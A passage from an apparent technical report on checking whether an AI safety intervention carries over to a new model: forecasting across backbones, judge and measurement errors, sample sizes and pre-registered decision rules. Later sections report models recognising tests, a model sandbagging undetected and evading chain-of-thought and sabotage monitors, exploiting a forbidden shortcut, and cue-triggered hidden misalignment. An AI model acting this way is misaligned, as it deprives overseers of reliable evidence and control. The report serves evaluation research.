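This can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the six backbones with the largest improvements are all Qwen models, the one at −1 is a Gemma model and the one at +3 is an OLMo model. To forecast the effect on another Qwen model, the developer can use the six Qwen results alone. They give a prediction interval of −12.0 to −5.3, which is much narrower than the interval from all eight.

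For a model from a fourth family, the developer has only three family averages, −8.7, −1 and +3. Their mean is −2.2, and the chance of harm is around 40%. The prediction interval runs from about −86 to +82 points, which is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. The 12% chance of harm that the developer would have reported by ignoring families is too high for a Qwen target and far too low for a target from another family.

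Published tests also rely heavily on Qwen models, so anyone combining their results should count the model families tested as well as the individual models. If the target model's family wasn't tested, they should forecast the effect on it separately.

### Why a successor may not fit the forecast

The prediction interval applies to models that are exchangeable with the tested ones. Higgins and colleagues define exchangeability as a judgement, made before seeing the results, that the effects may differ but there is no reason to expect any particular one to be larger or smaller than the others. That judgement doesn't hold if a known property of the models probably affects the result, unless the calculation accounts for that property.

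A successor often fails this condition. It may be more capable than every tested model, have had more safety training, and misbehave less to begin with, so the developer already has reasons to expect a different effect, and sometimes a smaller one. Testing more old models would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to the successor. The developer could fit a trend, such as the effect against model size, but would have to extend the line beyond the data, and eight scattered points are compatible with many lines.

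A developer can at least test the method on past results by leaving out the newest tested model and forecasting the effect on it from the older ones. If the backbone at +3 were the newest in the example, the forecast from the other seven would have given only a 3% chance of harm. The interval for the measured effect would have extended up to +2.1 points, so the actual result would have fallen outside it. One miss is weak evidence, but several in the same direction would mean that newer models respond differently.

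### What one or two backbones can establish

A test on a single backbone can show that the intervention is able to work, and a clear sign reversal there disproves a claim that it never does harm. But one backbone gives no estimate of τ, so it cannot give a prediction interval alone.

Results from two backbones give little information about the effect on an untested one. If the developer had tested only the first two, with effects of −12 and −10, the estimate of τ would be zero, because the effects differ by less than sampling error would normally produce. The full set of eight gives an estimate of 4.5. Even with τ at zero, the version of the formula that works with two studies gives an interval of −29 to +7, because its multiplier rises to 12.7.

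The developer could instead borrow τ from a similar intervention that others have tested on many models. If a single source model improved by 6 points with a standard error of 2, and τ is 4.5, the chance of harm on the target is about 19%. This estimate depends mostly on the borrowed value, so the developer has to explain why the effects of the two interventions should vary across models to a similar degree.

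Counting successes gives another limit, which doesn't assume that effects follow a bell curve. If an intervention improved all n models in a random sample, the share of models it harms could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This limit is 95% after one success, 78% after two and 31% after eight. A developer would need 59 successes in a row to show that the intervention harms fewer than 5% of models, and nobody has tested a safety intervention on 59 unrelated backbones. Testing the target model directly would be a better use of that effort.

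### Forecasts that use more than the measured effects

All these calculations use only the intervention's effects on other models. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasters can do better by also looking at the training data and the target model. A forecaster receives a target model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that training on the data will make the failure more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

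To find out which failures emerged, they fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, sampling 20 answers to each. They counted a failure as emerging if the rate of misaligned answers rose significantly, and by more than it usually does when the same model trains on harmless factual data. For the final test, they held out the five strongest models and nine of the datasets. Failures emerged in about 22% of the 426 test cases.

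Chen, Lee and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance. Three leading language models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when they saw only a sample of the data and descriptions of the target and the failure. Their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers added a table of weaker models' failure rates before and after training on the same dataset.

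The table is therefore useful evidence, and it supports the idea of forecasting from weaker models to stronger ones. Most of the gain came from the first model in the table, and adding models beyond about seven brought no further improvement. One likely explanation is that a single result is enough to tell whether the dataset is dangerous in general, while further results add little information about what is peculiar to the target model.

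The table can include only models that someone has already trained on the dataset. For a new dataset, it may have few rows or none, and the forecast then falls back towards the general frequency of the failure. In the benchmark, weaker models had already been trained on the test datasets, but a developer with a new safety dataset would have to pay for those training runs first.

Their best forecaster works without such a table. One language model reads the dataset and lists its problems, and another scores how strongly the data push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the untreated target shows it. This forecaster reached 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a version that did not read the data. Reading the intervention adds information that a prediction interval leaves out, and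 this can be done before anyone trains a model on the data.

The forecaster adds much less information about the target model. Three of its four inputs are the same for every target, and Chen, Lee and colleagues describe it as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. When they divided up the variation in outcomes across their training cases, the dataset accounted for up to 33%, the model for up to 19%, and the combination of model and dataset for up to 40%, though this last figure includes noise. A developer who has already chosen the data and wants to know how one new model will respond mainly needs to know the effect of that combination, which the forecaster barely captures. Africa and Holmes's results on OLMo also support this, since the effect depended on both the model and the task.

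The held-out models were also only modestly new. Of the five, only DeepSeek-V3.1 came from a developer with no model in the training set, and none is a frontier model by 2026 standards. Even so, the best forecasting method changed. On new datasets but familiar models, more flexible formulas scored up to 0.95 and the simple one 0.92. On the held-out models, which were stronger, the flexible formulas scored between 0.74 and 0.77 and the simple one 0.79. A developer who chose the most accurate method on familiar models would therefore have chosen a flexible formula, which was less accurate than the simple one on the stronger models.

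Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts as a safety intervention, by removing risky examples from a set of ordinary conversations before training. On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the increase in misaligned answers from 2.1 to 0.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples at random raised it to 4.1. On GPT-4.1, random removal worked better, cutting the increase from 1.3 points to 0.7, while removal based on the forecasts cut it to 1.2. When they used Petri to test the GPT-4.1 versions in simulated conversations, removing the risky examples had no clear advantage over keeping all the data.

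The benchmark tests only whether training makes a failure more common, so it is more useful for warning of harm than for estimating how much a safety method will help. It also covers only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples and measures failures with multiple-choice questions. A developer can use such a forecast to reject a dataset early or to decide which failures to test for first. The prediction interval still gives a more direct estimate of the size of the effect on the target, and a small test on the target can narrow it considerably.

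## Checking that the evaluation means the same thing on the new model

Forecasts from other models and tests on the target both depend on comparing scores, which is useful only if the evaluation measures the same behaviour on each model. Otherwise, an intervention can seem to fail or backfire on the target when all that has changed is how well the evaluation works.

### What equal scores should mean

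Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if people with the same level of a trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists test for it to check whether a questionnaire is biased against a group, such as non-native speakers. A safety evaluation has it if two models that behave equally badly when put to the same use get the same score. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that nobody can assume this, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data.

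A simple model of an automated judge, usually another language model that grades the answers, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If p is the true rate of bad answers, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If a judge flags a share s of bad answers and a share f of good ones, and the intervention changes neither share, the measured effect is (s − f) × d, where d is the true effect. With a judge that flags 90% of the source model's bad answers and 5% of its good ones, the measured effect is 85% of the true effect. If the judge flags only 60% of the target model's bad answers, because the target words them less bluntly, and still flags 5% of its good ones, the figure falls to 55%. The intervention then looks about a third weaker on the target, even if it works equally well on both models.

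Constant errors like these can't change the sign of the measured effect as long as s is larger than f, but an intervention that changes how the model writes can. Suppose an intervention lowers the target's true rate of bad answers from 20% to 15%. Before the intervention, the target adds disclaimers to its bad answers, and the judge catches half of them. The intervention removes the disclaimers, and the judge then catches 90%. The reported rate rises from 10% to 13.5%, so the intervention appears to make the target worse.

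To check for this, people can label a sample of answers from both models, with and without the intervention, not knowing which group each answer comes from. The developer then estimates s and f for each of the four groups and solves the formula for p.

A developer with scores from many models can run a different check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one behaviour should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. If scores on a jailbreak test correlate as strongly with scores on general knowledge tests as with scores on other jailbreak tests, the test probably measures ability as much as safety.

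### How much scores vary between identical runs

Some differences between scores are due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions) of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, for up to five passes through the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark each checkpoint fulfilled.

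Fine-tuning on this harmless data always made the two models fulfil more unsafe requests, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed, the widest range in the study. A nine-point difference between two runs could therefore come from chance in training alone.

Training for more epochs raised the rate or left it unchanged, depending on the model and dataset. The Llama model's rate stayed much lower when it trained on its own answers instead of human-written answers to the same questions. A higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, raised the Llama model's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

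Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its rate fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. OpenAI warned them that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, so they finished the experiment without ten of the 440 requests. The apparent reversal may therefore come from OpenAI's service rather than the model. A developer can guard against this by recording what the provider adds and comparing models only on the requests that all of them received.

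Later work found variation of a similar size from sampling alone. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's decision to refuse or comply changed between repeated runs on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a single run on a safe model typically scored 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap fell to 0.9 points, but this understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten used for the average. Models with their refusals removed needed fewer runs to give stable scores, so a number of runs that was enough for an unsafe source model may be too small for a safer target model.

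Two models can have the same total score but different individual failures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way fail on different attacks.

Repeating a test can also confirm an effect. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used five sampling seeds on each of six models to test a method that rescales some of a model's weights. Safety rates varied across seeds with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points, and the method's gains were far larger on every model. These repeats covered randomness in the answers but not in training.

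### Faults in the scoring

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this misses refusals that are worded differently. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a fine-tuned Llama model answered a racist request by telling the user to be ashamed. SORRY-Bench's judge classified this as a refusal, but a search for common phrases would have missed it. Reading a few dozen of the target's answers in each category usually reveals the problem.

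Two answers with the same label can also differ greatly in harm. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, the Llama and Mistral models' answers both got the label "fulfilled". A tool that estimates how toxic a text seems to readers scored Mistral's list of obscenities 0.899 out of 1 and Llama's harmless sentence about the economy 0.040. If an intervention's effect differs between two models, the developer should check whether the effect also differs on a graded measure of harm.

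Automated judges also disagree with each other. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score the same transcripts of company earnings calls. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52, and swapping one judge for another could change the sign of a result in later analysis. The same thing can happen with any quality that a judge has to interpret, though this study did not involve safety tests. Developers can score the answers with judges from at least two providers and use human labels where the judges disagree.

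A judge may also reward something irrelevant, such as length. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than the newer GPT-6 Astra, 58.4 to 56.9, but after a correction for length, Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. An intervention that shortens answers could appear harmful on such a test, so the developer should compare answers of similar length or use a correction fixed in advance.

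The chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, can also distort scores, as Wu and colleagues found with Qwen. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the tester leaves that field empty, so two models tested with "no system prompt" may be running under different conditions. The developer should print the exact text that each model receives and try to reproduce a published score before measuring any effect.

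A model can also look safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. Fraser and colleagues call their Llama and Mistral models instruction-tuned, but the names they give are those of the base versions. If they used the base versions, fulfilled requests may have risen partly because the models learned to answer requests of any kind. Giving a model harmless tasks of the same form and difficulty would show whether it is unable to do the harmful ones or is declining to.

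OpenAI built such a comparison into one of its tests. It gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut that was about as difficult as some of the easier problems in the set. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable hacker, so inability is unlikely to explain the difference.

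Scores near the floor or ceiling hide effects. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation:

| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | −10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | −0.4 |

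Astra's low starting rate left little room for improvement, but this only partly explains the smaller effect, because the proportional reduction also fell, from 57% on Sol to 12% on Astra. Astra may already do most of what the policy requires, or its remaining failures may be of a kind the policy doesn't cover. Testing on harder tasks, where Astra fails more often without the policy, would help distinguish between these explanations.

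The choice of prompts can also favour a newer model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts that attackers found to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. A new model that is no safer overall would still look better on prompts chosen because another model failed on them. It is fairer to give attackers the same amount of time with each model. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its graders and datasets. A developer should therefore rerun the source model on the current version of a test instead of relying on its old score.

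### Misalignment that the standard questions miss

An intervention can improve a model's answers to the usual questions but leave the bad behaviour intact elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced or removed misaligned answers to the eight open questions that researchers commonly ask, but misaligned answers returned when the prompts included cues from the training data.

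In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misalignment was broad and not limited to bad recipes.

In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and the cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. The table also shows a separate dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The cue for that dataset was a similar classroom request.

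| Training data | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

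A cue that reveals the problem in one model may not reveal it in another. Dubiński and colleagues also put the questions into a template for a web application built with Flask, a Python tool. In this format, the GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data gave 0.4% misaligned answers, which was not a substantial increase. The GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data showed a clear increase on the question about gender roles. A developer who validated the training method on GPT-4o with this template would have wrongly expected GPT-4.1 to pass.

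The template did raise misalignment in GPT-4o models trained on insecure code without the teaching requests, so a real difference between the two models is more likely than a failure of the test. But GPT-4o might respond to a cue that nobody tried.

The choice of test can reverse the measured effect of inoculation prompting on a single model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when the user asked for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers with no system prompt, and in none when the system prompt contained the inoculation instruction. With inoculation, the models from seven of ten training runs gave that name at most 1% of the time with no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the instruction. Inoculation therefore lowered the rate by about 30 percentage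 points when tested without a system prompt and raised it by nearly 100 when tested with the instruction.

Other prompts also brought the persona back, including an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the persona appeared in none of the answers from some training runs and in up to 90% of those from others. A second inoculation instruction had far fewer triggers, so testers can't assume that a list of triggers from one version of an intervention will cover the next.

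How well the remedies worked also depended on the model. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered its misalignment under the inoculation instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data helped DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Qwen.

Dubiński and colleagues ran small fine-tuning experiments and did not test full reinforcement learning, the setting in which Anthropic uses inoculation. They also excluded incoherent answers from the rates, and in some tests they excluded answers that contained code. If this filtering removes more answers from one model than from another, the rates cover different kinds of answers, so a developer should report how many answers were removed from each model.

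A developer who knows the harmful examples can write test prompts that share their topic, format and instructions, plus versions that paraphrase or reverse those instructions. The developer can then run all of these prompts on both models, with and without the intervention. This is much harder if the harmful examples entered the target's training by accident, because the developer doesn't know what cues to look for.

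### Three conditions, applied to a change of backbone

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a safety test. The test must have enough statistical power, its inputs must represent real use, and good results must extend beyond the items in the test. A test that meets all three conditions on the source model can fail any of them on the target model.

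Statistical power depends on how often the target model misbehaves. A model that would fail on 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts of a common benchmark. For a model that would fail on 0.1%, the chance is 59.4%, so passing every prompt is much weaker evidence against a failure rate that low.

Power also depends on how well the attack works on that model. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Suppose instead that the campaign was developed on the source and would succeed against an unsafe version of the target with probability only 0.3. A failure would then multiply the odds by (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.78, which is almost no evidence that the target is safe.

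Kaur therefore calls for a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. She adds that laboratories almost never report how often their tests catch such a model. When the backbone changes, the best control is a copy of the target with its refusals removed. *When No Benchmark Exists* used models like this to check that its scores change when safety is known to differ.

Benchmark prompts can be unrepresentative of real use even before the backbone changes. Kaur found that the prompts in two common benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. A more capable backbone widens the gap if people use it for tasks they would not have given the old one, such as working through a company's files as an agent. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue, from evidence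 they call preliminary, that answers to short hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what an agent does, because an agent receives far more information, can take many more actions and sees their consequences. If the target will work as an agent, the developer should test the intervention in the agent software that customers will use.

The target model may do well only on the test items if its developer trained it on the benchmark or on very similar prompts. Comparing its results on known items with its results on paraphrases, other languages and new kinds of attack can reveal this. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

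### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. OpenAI measured how often models showed this recognition in a simulation of how Astra would behave as a coding agent for OpenAI staff. It took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%.

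In the same simulation, 34 of Astra's turns were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. On tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the drop was 57%, so explicit recognition of a test does not explain the improvement. The earlier turns came from other models, so the simulation could still miss situations that only Astra would get into.

Outside testers found higher rates of recognition. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

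A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which every network and target was simulated. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, these results exaggerate the danger in real use.

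For questionnaires about a model's own character, the bias may grow from one generation to the next. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that detected an evaluation shifted their answers toward socially desirable ones by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models.

A developer can measure how often each model says it is being tested, with and without the intervention. If the intervention raises that rate, the model may have learned to recognise tests better instead of behaving better. OpenAI also showed a judge a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Both checks are incomplete because a model can recognise a test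 without writing that it does.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they could not reliably control their reasoning, even when told to avoid certain words.

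Six months later, this no longer held. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. Even telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

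This affects how to interpret the 53% fall in flags, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in that simulation from the models' reasoning. If the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the real improvement is smaller than 53%. If Astra's share is less than 47% of Sol's (34/73), there is no improvement. OpenAI does not report these shares for this simulation. Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of actions, such as the planted shortcut, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But a developer who saw only the flags could not tell whether the new model misbehaved less or its reasoning was harder to read.

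This can happen without anyone training a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and it does not attribute the increased control to the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat computation internally before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried mainly about the precedent for other companies, since later models might do more of their reasoning internally.

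A monitor that worked on one model generation needs a new test on the next, and again after any intervention that changes how the model reasons. The developer can have the target model carry out known misbehaviour in a simulation, mix records of it with ordinary ones, and measure how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. Running the test with and without the model's reasoning visible shows how much the monitor depends on that reasoning.

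Monitoring only a model's actions avoids some of this dependence. Forkast reports that action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI cautions that it is often impossible to tell from actions alone whether a model is deliberately underperforming or lacks the ability, so a low score on a test of dangerous skills is weaker evidence of safety when the model's reasoning is hard to read.

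## Testing the intervention on the model to be released

Once the evaluation works on the target model, the developer can use it to measure the intervention's effect on that model directly. The result is much more convincing if the developer plans the whole test beforehand, because someone who picks the prompts, the judge or the number of training runs after seeing the results can often find a combination that makes the intervention look good. A test of one stated claim, planned in advance, is called a confirmatory test.

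### The claim and the largest acceptable harm

The plan starts with a claim that the results could disprove, such as that the intervention lowers the rate of unsafe tool calls when the model works as a coding agent in English or Japanese. "The intervention makes the model safer" is too vague. The plan also fixes the prompts, the judge and the model settings.

The developer then writes down the largest harm they would accept, for the main behaviour and for each side effect. If the limit is 2 points, the whole 95% interval for the effect has to lie below +2. Without a limit, a small test that finds no significant harm looks like a pass, even though it could have missed a large harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same principle to changes caused by fine-tuning. When its test finds no change, the paper also reports how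 large a change the test could have missed.

### Running the target with and without the intervention

The test compares the target model with and without the intervention. For a training method, both versions start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the intervention. The judge should not know which version produced an answer.

The developer should also run a comparison where the true effect is zero. Kaplan draws two independent sets of answers from one unchanged model and checks that the difference is close to zero. For a training method, the equivalent is to repeat the training without the intervention, using new random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes the resulting spread as what one gets by "doing nothing at all". If the intervention's effect is no larger than this spread, the developer has no good evidence that the intervention did anything.

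### How many prompts the test needs

For two arms with separate prompts, 80% power and the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of prompts per arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

For a fall from 10% to 5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. Other aims need very different numbers.

| What the developer wants to show | Independent prompts |
|---|---|
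| A fall from 10% to 5% | 430 in each arm |
| The same fall, with both arms answering the same prompts | 220, each answered twice |
| No rise of more than 2 points, when the rate is really 5% in both arms | 1,860 in each arm |
| A remaining rate below about 1%, with no failures | 300 with the intervention |
| A remaining rate below about 0.1%, with no failures | 3,000 with the intervention |

The figure of 220 prompts assumes that the intervention corrects wrong answers on 6% of them and makes correct answers wrong on 1%. Using the same prompts in both arms helps because most get the same result in each and add no noise to the difference. Developers can easily get this calculation wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that a common shortcut gives half the required number of prompts with three of the five tools it compares.

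Ruling out a small harm takes over four times as many prompts as detecting the benefit, so a test only large enough to detect the benefit provides little evidence about side effects.

A clean result on 300 prompts is also harder to achieve than it seems. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs about 470 prompts for the same upper bound. For very rare harms, no realistic number of prompts is enough. Suppose a harm occurs either at some rate or at half that rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not even halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one.

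### Why repeated prompts count for less

All these figures assume independent prompts. Six wordings of one question are not independent, because a model that fails on one will often fail on the others. Kaplan therefore treats each question, rather than each wording, as the independent unit. The formula given earlier for models from one family also applies here, so n prompts with m wordings per question and a correlation of ρ between wordings count as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. With 72 questions, six wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, 432 prompts count as about 123. In the worst case, where all six wordings of a question succeed or fail together, 300 prompts without a failure count as 50, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 5.8%.

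Repeating a task word for word has the same problem. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 coding tasks, each run 13 times, for 468 comparisons per model. Its figures imply that these provided only as much information as 38 to 195 independent comparisons, depending on the model and the outcome. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, treating such repeats as independent makes the standard error too small.

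Repeats are still useful if the developer averages them for each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise in a model's answers to a given question from the noise in the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, which was the larger on most tests Wang examined. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when Wang ignored that they had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowered this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

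### Why one training run is not enough

When an intervention changes the weights, testing on more prompts does not reduce the chance variation between training runs. Suppose the rate of bad behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found, nine points over five runs, suggests a standard deviation of about 4. With one run in each arm, training variation alone gives the difference between arms a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a true fall of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it with 80% power would take about seven runs in each arm, even with unlimited prompts.

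Few developers have the compute to retrain a model with several seeds. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method and tests it on seven models, reports that doing so for all seven exceeded the researchers' compute budget. For two of the models, they instead sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from a single trained copy of each. They acknowledge that this does not replace retraining.

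The conclusions a developer can draw from a single training run depend on what they release. If they release the exact checkpoint they tested, finding no failures on 300 independent prompts still limits that checkpoint's failure rate to about 1% on prompts of that kind. They can also choose the safer of two tested checkpoints without knowing why it is safer. But they can't conclude that the intervention caused the difference, and neither result applies if they retrain the model or train it further.

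### Other contexts and side effects

The developer should set aside some prompts, languages and tasks and not use them to choose the intervention's settings. These should include the training-data cues that brought misalignment back in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Kaplan's experiments add the reasoning setting to this list. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A developer who tested only with reasoning on, the default, would have missed this decline, and customers who switched reasoning off to save money would have received the worse answers. Kaplan used two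 small open models and caused the harm deliberately, so the gap could be quite different on a frontier model.

Each side effect needs its own score. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Tests of a safety intervention should at least cover refusals of harmless requests, ordinary task performance and compliance with users who ask for the bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting increased this compliance on some models.

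Testing for many side effects makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail at least one test. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless intervention, and the tests are independent, the intervention will pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. The developer can use larger samples, or reserve strict limits for the few side effects that would cause real damage. The opposite error is more likely when the intervention needs to succeed on only one of several claims, because it may do so by luck. The developer then needs to correct for multiple comparisons, and *evalci* applies this correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

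### A decision rule written beforehand

The rule turns the results into a decision without further judgement. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a general form for outcomes where lower is better:

Pr(d < a) > c.

Here d is the true effect, a is the threshold it has to beat and c is the required probability. With a = 0 and c = 0.95, the developer adopts the intervention only if the probability that it helps is more than 95%. A complete rule would also require every side effect to stay within its limit, and would set a separate condition for releasing the model, such as an upper bound of 1% on the remaining rate of bad behaviour.

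The rule also has to cover an inconclusive result. A developer who keeps adding prompts until the test passes will eventually pass a useless intervention by chance. The FDA wants criteria for every point at which a trial could stop. A developer can do the same by allowing one extension of a fixed size and applying a stricter threshold each time it analyzes the results.

### When an untreated version costs too much

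Testing a training method on a very large model could double the cost of training, because the developer also has to train a version without the method for comparison. The developer can sometimes reduce this cost by starting from a late checkpoint and running only the last part of training twice, with and without the method. This measures the effect of applying the method late, which may differ from its effect over the full training.

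Medical researchers sometimes keep the untreated group small and supplement it with earlier data. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of secukinumab, a drug for inflammation of the spine. The trial had 24 treated patients and only 6 on placebo, because the researchers also used evidence from the placebo groups of eight earlier trials, equivalent to 43 more patients. One of the 6 improved, which was consistent with the earlier results. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) calculates what the result would have been if 4 of the 6 had improved. The estimated rate of improvement on placebo would have been 31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, even though two thirds of the new placebo patients would have improved.

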